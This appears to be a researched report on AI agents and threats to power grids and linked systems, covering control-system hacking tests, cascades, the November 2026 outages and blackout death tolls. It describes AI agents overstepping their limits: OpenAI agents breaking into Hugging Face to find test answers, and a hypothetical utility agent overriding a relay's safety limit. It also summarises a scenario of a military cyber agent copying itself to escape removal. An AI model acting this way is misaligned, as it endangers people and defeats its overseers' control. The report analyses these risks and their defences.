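AISI has no product to sell, and its results were less dramatic. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an Anthropic model was the first to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial control exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

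Obscurity has also protected control systems. Wilson (2026) writes in the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* that attacks on industrial equipment used to require specialized knowledge and months of expensive planning. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, warns in CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) that this protection is disappearing because an attacker can have an agent learn how the systems work.

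A test by the security company Frenos partly supports Hultquist. Its researchers gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the ten built complete plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36% of attempts and the best American one in 5%. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check whether the lower-scoring ones lacked the knowledge or refused to help.

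Frenos sells security services to industrial companies, which gives it a reason to publicize alarming results. It also tested only planning, not execution. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time on real equipment, the whole plan works only about 12% of the time. An agent that can recover from a failed step would do better, and the models in Booz Allen's laboratory adapted when something blocked them. But an agent on a real control network may not get many chances to retry, because a failed step can set off an alarm.

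It is hard to tell how much of the work AI does in real attacks. On August 17, CBINEWS wrote that there was no evidence of AI in a series of attacks on American water systems. Three days later, TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* described an active threat to energy, water and agricultural companies. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, reports evidence that Iranian hackers are using AI for attacks on infrastructure. Asking a chatbot to write malware counts as using AI, but it is very different from having an agent carry out the attack.

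Some attackers don't need to cross the gap. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites CISA warnings about AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers, including some that their owners had connected directly to the internet. Disconnecting those controllers from the internet would probably help more than better defenses against agents.

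### Cutting power

Human attackers have cut power at least twice. No public case or test shows an AI agent doing so on a working grid, but agents have moved equipment in a laboratory, which suggests that some could.

The blackouts in Ukraine were small compared with the events in the previous section. Kyiv lost 200 MW, less than a twentieth of what the sabotage near Cologne took offline. To cause a larger blackout, an attacker would have to hit many places at once or catch the grid at a vulnerable moment. Agents could help with both. Thousands of copies of an agent can work in parallel, whereas a team of people can attack only a few companies at a time. An agent can also wait for a vulnerable moment, since AI "doesn't have the problem with patience", as Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, points out.

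Restoring power by hand would also take longer after a larger attack. One of the Ukrainian companies lost 30 substations in 2015 and restored them in about three hours. Ten crews could do that if each needed an hour per substation, including travel. The same crews would need 30 hours to restore 300 substations.

That is still far from a permanent blackout, but staff would have to run the grid by hand until someone had cleaned or replaced the control system. The IT Nerd cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could *fully* sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. A utility that can't fully sustain it may still keep most of its customers supplied. But the Ukrainian companies needed some manual control for more than two months, and their staff were used to operating switches by hand. A utility that has automated more of its grid may have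 fewer people who know how.

### Destroying equipment

In the Aurora test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory subjected a generator to violent mechanical shocks using only digital commands. The generator shook, threw off parts and began to smoke. It would have failed sooner if the researchers had not paused between shocks to inspect the damage.

The Idaho test proved that software commands can destroy a large machine, but it didn't prove that this would be easy in a working power station. The researchers knew the generator and controlled everything around it. A large power station's generators may be several hundred times as powerful as the one tested, and they have more protection. Utilities have also had since 2007 to guard against this particular attack.

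Attackers may have tried something similar in Kyiv in 2016. Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attack had a second part, meant to disable protective relays so that restoring the power would damage equipment. That part failed, apparently because of mistakes in the code. An AI agent that can test and repair its own tools might have avoided those mistakes or caught them in time.

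Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear program, destroyed equipment, probably about a thousand centrifuges. But the Financial Times notes that it took years to prepare, and that its makers tested it on a physical replica they had built of the Iranian system. An agent can do the reading and programming faster. Building a replica would still be hard for it, though a good simulation might sometimes be enough.

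Russia's later behavior also suggests that this stage is difficult. Russia had the motive to cripple Ukraine's grid and years of experience inside it. Yet from October 2022 it relied mainly on missiles and drones, which by Ukraine's count had destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity by mid-2024, or 4,000 times the capacity of the Aurora generator. A country already at war may prefer the more reliable weapon, so this doesn't prove that a cyberattack could not have done the same. But it is some evidence that, for people at least, explosives are a far easier way to do lasting damage. Whether the same holds for AI agents is unknown, because no public test has measured their ability to destroy large grid equipment.

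### Military agents that nobody can remove

Dubber and Lazar (2025) are more worried. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they argue that a military AI cyber agent, one that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself, could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent.

The argument begins with the incentives of states. Governments already see threatening to disrupt electricity, fuel and water as a way to coerce their enemies, so they would probably design AI agents to attack infrastructure. Smaller countries might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their leadership, as a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons. States that fear falling behind would deploy these agents before testing them properly.

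The second step concerns what happens if a state loses control of an agent. Unlike a rogue tank, the agent would not run out of fuel. It could copy itself to computers around the world, or split itself across many machines so that it kept working when defenders shut some down. Defenders could never be sure they had found every piece, and the agent could go on attacking power systems for years. If people could still make decisions and run their grids by hand, this would be a catastrophe without a takeover, though an unusually long one.

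Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. They doubt that such agents would be too fragile, because computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield and two simple programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. They doubt that defenders would notice a large model copying itself, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected promptly. They also doubt that a treaty would work, because states cannot easily verify compliance and because code leaks.

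The first step seems plausible, and the second depends on how well an agent can work when it is spread across distant machines. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that this slows a model down, but consider it an engineering problem that may take a few years to solve. For a rough estimate of the slowdown, suppose each *token*, the small piece of text a model produces at a time, has to pass through 60 machines with a delay of 0.05 seconds between them. Each token would then take three seconds. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in a typical Zero Energy run. Even if it wrote only 1% of them and read the rest quickly, the writing would take 25 days, compared with 15.4 hours for the whole run in AISI's test. An agent could avoid the delay by staying in one data center, but then the center's owner could switch it off. Smaller models would need fewer machines, and an agent that nobody can find might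 not need to work quickly.

An agent that can survive on the internet may also be unable to damage a grid. Neither WannaCry nor NotPetya caused a blackout, and both mostly damaged ordinary office computers. Dubber and Lazar's worked example is an attack on an election authority's records, which would be serious but would not require the last three stages described here. They called the final phase of an attack, in which the agent does the intended harm, the weakest link. The 2026 laboratory tests weaken that reservation, but they don't show an agent carrying out this phase at many utilities.

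### Varied equipment and manual control

Critics of such scenarios can point out that two substations may have equipment from different makers and decades, so commands that open a switch at one may do nothing at the other. Crews can also operate many switches by hand. Some protection is purely physical, such as a fuse that melts or a valve that releases pressure from a transformer, and no one can turn it off through a network.

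Some of these defenses hold up better than others. AI agents most threaten the protection that comes from variety in equipment, since they are good at adapting tools to unfamiliar systems. That variety was also never complete. The Polish attackers disrupted more than 30 wind and solar farms in a day, which suggests that the sites had a good deal in common. Manual control is more robust, but it depends on having enough trained people. Physical protection should work as well against an AI agent as against a person, although it may not cover every way of damaging a machine.

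CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* finds that generative AI has made attacks faster and cheaper without changing what they look like. If so, familiar defenses should still work, and Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that security experts believe they largely do. But cheaper attacks may also be more frequent, and a utility that could survive one serious intrusion a year might not survive one a week.

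Dubber and Lazar recommend many of the same defenses, including separate networks, manual overrides and records that don't depend on computers. They add that operators have known about these measures for years but have often neglected them because of the cost. So the disagreement is mostly about whether utilities will pay for protection in time.

Robert Lee, who co-wrote the 2016 analysis and now runs Dragos, takes a middle position. In the Financial Times article, he says that the threat is less bad than people want to imagine but "worse than most people realise". He is one of many security professionals who think that AI leaders' worst-case scenarios distract from the crime and warfare that AI already assists. Of defending against the threat, he says, "Can we win? Yes. Are we going to? No." Dragos sells industrial security, so it profits from fear of attacks, but it also investigates real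 intrusions. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that state-backed attackers are already mapping how industrial equipment works. Attackers who only wanted to steal data would have little reason to do that.

### Damage that nobody planned

An agent might also get into a control system without being told to attack it, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for test answers. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. An agent that merely searched the network for a file could therefore crash an old controller. In many cases the equipment would keep running on its last settings, but operators would lose the ability to monitor it, as they did in Poland. An hour of this is usually harmless, but it could be dangerous if a line failed during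 that time.

Lasting damage by accident is less likely, because equipment has protection designed to prevent it. The worrying case is an agent that overrides this protection to complete its task. Suppose a utility tells its own agent to keep a generator running, but a relay keeps disconnecting the generator because it is overheating. The agent might take the misaligned step of raising the relay's temperature limit, and the generator could then burn out. The agent would not need to break in, because the utility had already given it access to the controls. A separate temperature switch that is wired directly to the generator's breaker, and that the agent cannot control, would still shut the generator down.

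## What happens when banks, cloud services and the grid depend on one another?

Banks and electricity companies rely on each other and on services that other firms run, such as telephone networks and cloud computing. A hard-wired switch can protect a generator from its owner's software, but it cannot help the owner when one of those services fails. A card payment passes through data centers and telephone cables, which need electricity. The electricity company needs phone and data links to reach its substations and crews, and it may use cloud services for forecasting and billing. It also needs a market to settle which plants will run tomorrow, and credit to trade there.

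Because these systems depend on one another, a failure in one could in principle spread to the others and then worsen the original failure. Whether this happens in practice depends mostly on how long each company can operate without the others. The times below are typical, but individual sites differ a lot.

| What fails | Who needs it | What takes over | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Data centers | Batteries, then diesel generators | Minutes, then one to three days |
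| Grid power | Mobile phone masts | Batteries | Two to eight hours |
| Grid power | Shops and cash machines | Often nothing | Not applicable |
| Grid power | Substation controls | Batteries | About eight hours |
| Telecoms | Electricity companies | Their own radio and fiber links | As long as those links have power |
| Cloud services | Banks and electricity companies | A second site or provider | Indefinitely, if the switch works |
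| Power market | Electricity companies | Grid operators order plants to run | Days or longer |
| Credit | Electricity companies | Cash and agreed bank loans | Days to weeks |

During the Iberian blackout of 2025, mobile coverage got worse through the afternoon as backup batteries at the masts ran out, and many shops could take only cash.

Diesel generators can keep running after their stored fuel is gone if tankers deliver more. A data center that uses 20 megawatts burns roughly 130,000 liters of diesel a day, or about four tanker loads. A region with 4,000 megawatts of data centers would need about 750 loads a day. The drivers would need working phones, open roads and a way to get paid, so generators that run on stored fuel at first may depend on all of these systems by the third day.

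Financial trouble usually reaches electricity companies more slowly. Companies that sell power in advance must deposit cash as security when prices rise. In September 2022, after Russia had cut gas supplies to Europe, Finland and Sweden offered their power companies about $33 billion in loans and guarantees, because even sound producers risked running out of cash. The governments had days to arrange the money, and no blackout followed.

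### Why linked networks can collapse suddenly

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) models how failures can pass back and forth between two networks that depend on each other. Its example is Italy's 2003 blackout, in which power station shutdowns caused communication equipment to fail, and more power stations then failed.

The model has two networks, such as power stations and communication hubs. Lines connect the stations to one another at random, and other lines connect the hubs. Each station also has one partner hub, and if either partner fails, so does the other. A station or hub also fails if it loses its connection to the largest working group in its own network.

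When some stations fail at random, their partner hubs fail too. This breaks the hub network into pieces, and every hub outside the largest piece also fails. Those hubs' partner stations then fail, which breaks up the power network further. This continues until nothing more fails.

Suppose each station or hub has *k* lines on average, and a share *p* of the stations survives the initial damage. In very large networks, the share *P* of all stations still working at the end satisfies

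*P* = *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kP*</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

The part in brackets is the chance that a station has at least one line to the working group. It is squared because the partner hub must meet the same condition. For a single network, the formula is the same without the square. The table gives the results for *k* = 4.

| Stations removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, linked networks |
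|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

A single network declines gradually and does not disappear until 75% of its stations are gone. The linked pair holds up almost as well at first, but one more percentage point of damage then destroys what remains. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few very well-connected hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, make a linked pair more fragile, because a major hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected partner in the other.

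The model has an obvious weakness in that it leaves out batteries and people. A real substation that loses contact with its control room normally keeps running, as the Polish wind and solar farms did in December 2025. In a follow-up published the same year as the original paper, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed that the decline becomes gradual again if enough stations and hubs can work without their partners.

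In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Mert Korkali and colleagues used models that calculate how power flows through the grid. They found that closer links between the grid and its communications usually made the grid less vulnerable, because better information helps to stop a cascade of failures. Closer links did harm only in an extreme case where losing communications immediately caused failures on the grid.

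The later work describes the first minutes of a failure more realistically. But batteries run down, and a station that can work alone for eight hours depends fully on its partner after that. Buldyrev's model may therefore describe the second or third day of a long blackout better than the beginning.

### Six days in November

Americans had an unplanned lesson in dependence between November 12 and 17, 2026, when several large services failed in quick succession.

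| Date | What failed | How long | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12–13 | Microsoft 365, including email | 23 hours 50 minutes | A hidden defect, exposed by heavy load |
| November 13 | Air traffic control network | 4 hours 45 minutes | A router installation |
| November 16 | Some JPMorgan Chase transactions | Part of the day | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store | Part of the day | A faulty internal update |

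*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries. According to Microsoft's final report (2026), three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could normally have handled the load, but the bug made them stop responding.

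The system then sent their traffic to the remaining servers, as designed. Microsoft's preliminary review, reported in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), found that nearly 14% of capacity was unavailable at the start and more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. The initial loss would have raised the load on the remaining servers by about 16%. At the worst point, those still working would have had to carry over five times their normal share, so this was a cascade much like the one with the three power lines.

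The air traffic failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 13. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude flights, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them. The agency found no sign of a cyberattack.

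The network was receiving roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which a modern web server could handle easily but which overwhelmed the FAA's aging equipment. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) traces the flood to a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where technicians had tried and failed to install a router on October 21. They returned on November 13, and one of them "ultimately forced it through" despite a fault in the fiber-optic line, according to the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford. The messages spread over a backup copper line, and controllers had trouble on both their main and backup channels.

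The parties still disagree about who was at fault. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames the contractor's configuration and poor monitoring, but he admitted that the FAA's oversight was too weak, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). In both accounts, one installation in Arkansas disrupted flights across the country, and no AI agent or attacker was involved.

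Officials found no link between the outages. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on November 17 that there was "zero evidence" of hackers or a hostile state behind them, as reported by Price and Cooper (2026), in *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*. He spoke before the investigations had finished, but the more detailed explanations that Microsoft and the FAA gave later also describe separate faults. (There was one real attack that week, on the software company Optimizely, but it affected fewer than 5% of its customers.)

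Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for four large failures in one week. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about broken services, normally records a little more than one large outage a week and counted four that week. If outages are independent and average 1.2 a week, four or more should occur in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. Downdetector also recorded two busier weeks in the previous year. Coincidence explains the size of the failures less well, since Microsoft's was Downdetector's largest in over a year and the ground stop was the longest since September 2001.

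### Did a rush to fix bugs contribute?

Senator Mark Warner has blamed organizations rushing to patch flaws that AI tools now find faster than companies can fix them. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, adds that AI helps engineers write code faster than their colleagues can review it. In both cases, AI would cause outages indirectly, even if no agent did anything wrong. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has published evidence tying any of the November failures to a rushed security fix.

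The air traffic case doesn't fit this explanation well. L3Harris was replacing old copper lines with fiber, a project already more than 70% complete, and installing equipment caused the trouble. Microsoft's defect came with a July update that may have been rushed, but Microsoft has not said so. Apple and Chase have disclosed too little to judge. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the failures were ordinary cascades of a kind that has happened for decades.

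Outages in Downdetector's American and British data have fallen since about 2022, which is also evidence against a general rise in failures. But the trend isn't enough to test Warner's claim. If companies now make twice as many changes and each is half as likely to cause an outage, the total stays the same, and a few rushed changes might still be dangerous. A test would require data on how many changes each company made, how quickly it tested them and which ones failed, and companies rarely publish this.

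### One update, 8.5 million crashes

A hurried security update can do enormous damage. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers. The file made part of CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st piece of information when it expected only 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals, banks and emergency call centers lost their systems.

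CrowdStrike's file caused a common-mode failure, whereas Microsoft's outage in 2026 was mainly a cascade. Spare servers can stop a cascade, but spares running the same program would not have helped against CrowdStrike's file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the damaged computers could not start properly, so many needed repair by hand, and some companies took days to recover. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 computers instead. The company later introduced staged releases of this kind.

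Staged releases leave the customers who get an update last exposed for longer to any attack it was meant to stop. As AI gets better at finding flaws, each hour of delay may become more dangerous, so companies may feel pressure to skip the wait just when they are releasing more updates than ever.

### When one large bank cannot pay

Chase's bug delayed some transactions for part of a day. Economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied a much worse case in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020). They used records of payments on Fedwire, a system American banks use to pay one another, to calculate what would have happened if one bank had been able to receive money all day but not send any.

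Banks rely on the payments they receive during the day to fund the ones they send. Suppose a big bank normally receives $100 billion a day from other banks and sends them the same amount. If it still receives payments but cannot send any, it ends the day with an extra $100 billion, and the other banks are short by that amount in total. The study counts a bank as impaired if its reserves, the money in its account at the Federal Reserve, fall far below their usual level.

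Economists estimated that if an attack stopped one of the five most active banks from sending payments, it would impair an average of 38% of the rest of the network, weighted by the banks' assets. If nervous banks also held back their own payments, the missing payments could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. A fraud-screening agent that froze every outgoing payment at a large bank would have much the same effect as such an attack.

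The 38% is not an estimate of how many banks would go bankrupt. The missing money still exists in the stricken bank's account, and the Federal Reserve can lend to the other banks or keep Fedwire open late. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft, 2022) examines a real multi-day attack that disrupted a company providing technology to banks. Some of the company's customers sent fewer payments, and the banks expecting that money ran short. Those banks used their reserves or borrowed, and the shortage spread no further. The attack was far smaller than the loss of a top-five bank, but it is encouraging that the buffers worked.

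### A fictional cascade through several sectors

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, describes a hypothetical scenario, set in July 2028, in which AI agents connect failures like these. Each agent reacts sensibly to the information it has, but together they cause days of chaos. Some of the steps in the scenario have already happened in some form.

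| Step in the story | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| A minor bug disables a provider that manages traffic for many internet services | Yes, for example at Cloudflare in November 2025 |
| Companies' agents rent servers from rival cloud firms | Partly. Ordinary software moves traffic automatically, but there is no known mass move between rivals |
| The rivals' agents mistake the rush for an attack and restrict access | Partly. In July 2024, an error in Microsoft's automatic defenses made a real attack worse |
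| Companies switch to their own servers, and power companies' agents respond to the extra demand with rolling blackouts | No |
| Self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances | Partly. Waymo's driverless taxis stalled during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025 |
| Small investors' trading agents cause wild price swings until all markets close | Partly. Trading programs have caused brief crashes, but never a general closure |

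The weakest step is the spread of the crisis from the cloud to the grid. If 100,000 companies each switched on servers drawing 20 kilowatts, they would add 2,000 megawatts, less than 0.3% of peak demand in the United States. A sudden loss of demand is more plausible, because data centers in Virginia have already disconnected from the grid at the same time.

A story with many steps is also less likely than it seems. If each of the five steps after the first bug had an even chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only one time in 32. The essay argues that its warning doesn't depend on these details, since agents could combine in many other ways. That is fair, but it makes the warning hard to test. Simulating interactions between agents from different companies and sectors would help, and the essay suggests that AI companies run such simulations and publish the results.

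The essay also criticizes governments for hardly discussing such system-wide risks. This criticism is less true now. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered how groups of agents might depart from their users' aims.

### Who supervises the suppliers?

Bank regulators traditionally leave each bank to check its own suppliers. But a bank can see only its own contract with a cloud company, so it cannot tell how many of its rivals would fail with it. To address this, a 2023 law lets the UK Treasury designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the country's financial system.

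A designated company has to identify its weak points, test whether it could keep essential services running in a severe disruption, and report serious incidents to regulators and to the financial firms it serves. The regulators can demand information and order changes. They cannot fine the company, but they can criticize it publicly or restrict its business with financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies. By then, the European Union had designated 19 suppliers under a similar law, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

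The Financial Policy Committee judged in November that the British regime "would only partially address some risks relating to frontier AI". The regime is mostly about keeping services running, so it likely doesn't cover an AI model that stays online but gives a hundred banks the same bad advice. Another likely gap is open-weight models, which a bank can download and run itself, so there may be no supplier to supervise. The regime also doesn't cover an agent that a bank's customer chooses and runs at home.

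Regulators also lack a complete record of which companies depend on which. From March 18, 2027, British financial firms will have to report their important suppliers in a common format, which should make shared suppliers easier to find. The reports won't cover the electricity companies that use the same cloud services. Even if a bank uses two cloud providers, both may depend on the same depot for diesel in a long blackout.

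## How many deaths and how much loss could follow?

Blackouts kill people mostly indirectly, when something they depend on stops working. The death certificate often lists a heart attack or lung disease that nobody connects with the power cut, so official counts tend to be too low. Most of what researchers know comes from estimates of *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what would be normal for the same days or weeks.

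### How blackouts kill

In a blackout, people who rely on electric medical equipment are at risk first. In New York City, 7.6% of households include such a person, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. KUT's *One year later, many question the 'official' number of deaths* (2022) reports that someone died during the Texas blackout of February 2021 while trying to recharge a breathing machine in a car.

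Other people are harmed by what they use in place of electricity. A generator or charcoal grill used indoors can fill a home with odorless carbon monoxide, and candles start fires. Such accidents caused four of the eight deaths that officials reported after the 2025 Iberian blackout, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026).

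Power outages make tall buildings harder to live in. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how the 2003 blackout stopped elevators and the pumps that supply drinking water to buildings with more than six floors. Frail people had to climb stairs, ambulances took longer to arrive and pharmacies closed.

Heating and air conditioning also stop, so the number of deaths depends heavily on the weather. Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the 2021 storm and blackout. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 were from hypothermia, 25 from existing illnesses that got worse (for example, because dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped) and 19 from carbon monoxide.

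Some dangers appear only after several days, as water tanks empty and hospital generators run out of diesel. Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, uses more than 100 liters of clean water per session, and most patients need three sessions a week. Insulin keeps for about four weeks at room temperature, so a missed delivery is a bigger problem for a diabetic than a warm refrigerator.

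A blackout's duration usually matters more than its area. Doubling the number of people who lose power for one evening roughly doubles the number who face the same dangers, but extending the blackout to a month exposes the same people to dangers that did not exist on the first evening.

### Four measured tolls

New York City lost power for up to 29 hours on August 14 and 15, 2003, in hot weather. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated the blackout's effect on deaths by fitting a statistical model to the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%), for a total of about 90 excess deaths. The risk of dying stayed slightly higher for the rest of August, so the blackout did not just bring forward deaths that were a few days away.

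The Iberian blackout lasted about ten hours and came in mild weather. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained a model on deaths from 2010 to 2024 and used it to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. By the end of the second day after the blackout, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted (interval 28 to 300), with the clearest rise among women aged 85 and over. Officials had confirmed seven deaths from the blackout. Portugal had no clear rise. Over the whole week, Spain's excess fell to 72 (−202 to 319), so some of the victims may have been people who would have died within days anyway. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, but its interval also included zero.

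The Texas blackout came during a severe freeze. *Data analysis estimates 700 deaths in Texas from Winter Storm Uri* (Lawrence, 2021) cites a University of Houston survey that found 69% of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours. BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths (range 426 to 978) in the week ending February 20, after predicting weekly deaths from the 2015–2019 pattern and subtracting COVID-19 deaths. Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised on that analysis, later estimated 814, but called the number "very, very preliminary".

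Karlinsky argues in HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) that the outage caused most of these deaths, because neighboring states also had bad weather but kept their power and saw no similar rise in deaths. This is a good argument against blaming the storm alone, but it doesn't show how many people the same blackout would have killed in April, since an unheated house is deadly only when it is very cold outside.

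Nursing homes allow a cleaner comparison. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compares Florida homes that all went through Hurricane Irma in 2017. Residents of homes that lost power had roughly 25% higher mortality after a week and 10% higher after 30 days. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* also found higher mortality in Texas homes that lost power or water.

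The longest of these blackouts followed Hurricane Maria, which destroyed Puerto Rico's grid on September 20, 2017. By the end of the year, the average household had gone 84 days without electricity and 68 days without water, according to the Harvard Gazette. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back a month after the storm.

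Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. It later accepted the estimate in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, which was 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018 (interval 2,658 to 3,290). That estimate accounts for people who left the island. Researchers expect fewer deaths in a smaller population, so the same number of actual deaths means a larger excess. Without this adjustment, the estimate falls to 1,191. A Harvard survey of 3,299 households estimated 4,645 deaths, but its interval was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the households had reported only 38 deaths after the storm.

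Deaths caused by the outage are hard to separate from deaths caused by the hurricane. Healthcare Dive reports that the Harvard researchers attributed about one death in ten to the hurricane itself and a third to delayed or interrupted medical care. If those shares apply to the official toll of 2,975, the loss of power may have contributed to between 1,000 and 2,700 deaths. The upper figure is probably too high because it includes everyone who died in the aftermath, and blocked roads and ruined homes would have killed some of them even if the power had stayed on.

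### Scaling up from New York

About 8 million people lived in New York in 2003, so 90 deaths in roughly a day is about 11 per million people per day. For 90 million people, that rate gives about 1,000 deaths in a day, 7,000 in a week and 30,000 in a month.

The table calculates the same rate for the other blackouts. The figures for Texas and Puerto Rico include some deaths from the weather.

| Blackout | People without power | Average length | Excess deaths | Per million people per day |
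|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 45 million | 10 hours | 167 | 9 |
| New York, 2003 | 8 million | About a day | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 20 million | 42 hours | 702 | 20 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 days | 2,975 | 11 |

The rates are surprisingly similar, given that the blackouts lasted from ten hours to twelve weeks. This is partly coincidence, since Spain's rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 16, and Puerto Rico's death count covers two months more than its 84 days without power. But the table shows how much duration matters. Puerto Rico had about 18 times as many deaths as Spain, with less than a tenth of the population.

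The straight-line estimate could still be far too high for a month-long blackout. Some of New York's deaths came from the shock of the first night, which would not recur. The death rate may also fall after a few days because the frailest people would already have died. Most importantly, engineers restore power gradually. If half the region has power again after three days, 90 million people would not be without power for the whole month.

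The straight-line estimate could also be far too low. Around half a million Americans are on dialysis, so a region of 90 million people would have about 130,000 dialysis patients. Most people die within a couple of weeks of stopping treatment. If a fifth of the region's patients couldn't reach a working clinic, about 26,000 would die, almost as many as the straight-line estimate for all causes together.

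Puerto Rico could also get help from outside. Some dialysis centers brought in generators and water filters from the mainland, and many people moved there. The mainland had about 100 people for each person on the island. If 90 million Americans lost power, there would be fewer than three people outside the blackout region for each person in it. A month-long total blackout of that size might kill between 10,000 and a few hundred thousand people, and no past event is similar enough to narrow the range much.

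### Would 90% of Americans die in a year without power?

A much larger number comes from debates about the *electromagnetic pulse* (EMP), a burst of radio energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground, which can damage electronics over a wide area. The often-repeated claim that such an attack could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year goes back to a hearing on July 10, 2008, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

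At the hearing, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel in which 90% of the population is dead a year after an attack. He asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on the threat, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He said the country had no experience of such a loss, but that the remaining 10%, or 30 million people, was probably about as many as could survive "as a basically rural economy".

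The number therefore began in fiction, and an expert then endorsed it with one sentence of reasoning. Power Magazine reports that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, later told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, two-thirds and 90%, and referred to the commission's 2008 report. Another member of the commission, quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, gave its estimate as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", which is very different from 270 million.

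Graham's result depends on the year used for comparison. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 and 76 million in 1900, when very few homes had electricity. Using 1900 would imply that 75% of the 2008 population would die. Neither year is a good guide, because Americans in 1900 had horses and knew how to farm with them, while Americans today have better seeds, millions of trucks and far more grain in storage.

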